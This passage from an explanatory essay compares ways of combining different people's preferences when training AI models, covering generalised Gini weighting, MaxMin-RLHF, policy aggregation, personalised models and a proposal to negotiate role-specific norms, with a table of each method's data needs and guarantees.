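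This works well when the weights belong to one user. When a decision affects several people, someone still has to choose how to combine their rewards. Vamplew and colleagues discuss one option, a generalised Gini function, which sorts utilities from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones more weight. With weights of 3/4 and 1/4, utilities of 4 and 4 score 4, while 9 and 2 score 3.75. Like maximin, this requires knowing who is worse off. Stakeholders could instead vote on the policies, but voting takes time and is subject to Arrow's impossibility theorem.

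Many chatbot answers affect mainly the person who asked, so a company may not need to combine different people's rewards. It can train separate models for separate groups, or one model that adapts to each user. A student from a poor family could then hear about Pell Grants even if most users would rather not hear about them. Halpern and colleagues mention other ways to use separate models, such as showing several answers side by side or writing a statement that all the groups can accept.

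Personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. It also works badly when the answer one user gets affects other people. For example, a landlord and a tenant might each be told that the other must pay for a broken boiler, but only one of those answers can be right. Personalisation also can't satisfy two patients who need the same kidney, because the hospital can give it to only one of them.

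### What each method needs

| Method | Information it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | One comparison per person | Distortion of at most order η² if it always gives the answer with the highest reward |
| Maximal lotteries and Nash learning | One comparison per person | Wins at least half the comparisons with any alternative; distortion of about η/2 |
| Two comparisons per person, or one graded comparison | Utilities that are weighted sums of features, with weights of the same overall size for everyone | Recovers the full spread of preferences |
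| MaxMin-RLHF | Who made each comparison, and rewards that show which group is worse off | Aims for the highest possible reward for the worst-off group |
| Policy aggregation | Everyone's reward function in any units, and an agreed list of actions | Everyone prefers the result to at least 37% of policies |
| Separate rewards | A reward for each value or person | Good policies for many sets of weights, but no way to choose the weights |
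| Separate models | Which group each user belongs to | No need to combine rewards when an answer affects only its user |

A company with an ordinary set of anonymous comparisons can use only the first two methods. Recording who made each comparison takes little effort and makes several of the other methods possible, so it seems worth doing even before the company chooses a method. For a shared decision where nobody can say whose gains are larger, policy aggregation assumes the least about people's utility scales, but only if there is a natural way to count the options.

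### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't try to maximise people's combined preferences. They object that doing so is computationally intractable and gives people reasons to misreport what they want. The combined preferences may also fail to reflect what is good for people or what they would accept as legitimate. They propose instead that each AI system follow norms that suit its role, negotiated by the people it affects. A tutor and a medical assistant would follow different norms, and neither would need to represent the preferences of humanity as a whole.

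They also point out that annotators often aren't reporting their overall preferences. Someone who picks the more harmless of two answers is applying a criterion, and might personally prefer the other. If we treat such judgements as utilities, we may average things that don't measure how well off anyone is.

One objection is that people also disagree about norms, so relying on norms only replaces one disagreement with another. Halpern and colleagues make a similar point about written constitutions, which set out principles for an AI model to follow. A constitution is itself a product of aggregation, and someone must use judgement when its principles conflict. Similarly, if a tutor's norms require it both to be honest and to encourage the student, somebody has to decide what it should say about a bad essay.

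Negotiating norms can be easier than adding utilities, because people can agree on a norm for different reasons. A patient may want medical records kept private out of embarrassment, and a hospital may want the same to avoid lawsuits. Both can accept a rule against disclosure without anyone working out which of them gains more. Each only needs to prefer the rule to having no agreement. The outcome therefore depends on what happens if talks fail, so a company that can release its product without an agreement will have more power than the people who use it.

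When people can't agree on a norm, they may have to vote, and then they face the usual problems of voting. But even a partial agreement can make annotators' judgements easier to combine. If a tutoring company and its students agree that a good hint shouldn't give away the solution, annotators can judge whether each hint does so. Any remaining disagreements between annotators are more likely to come from mistakes, which averaging can reduce.
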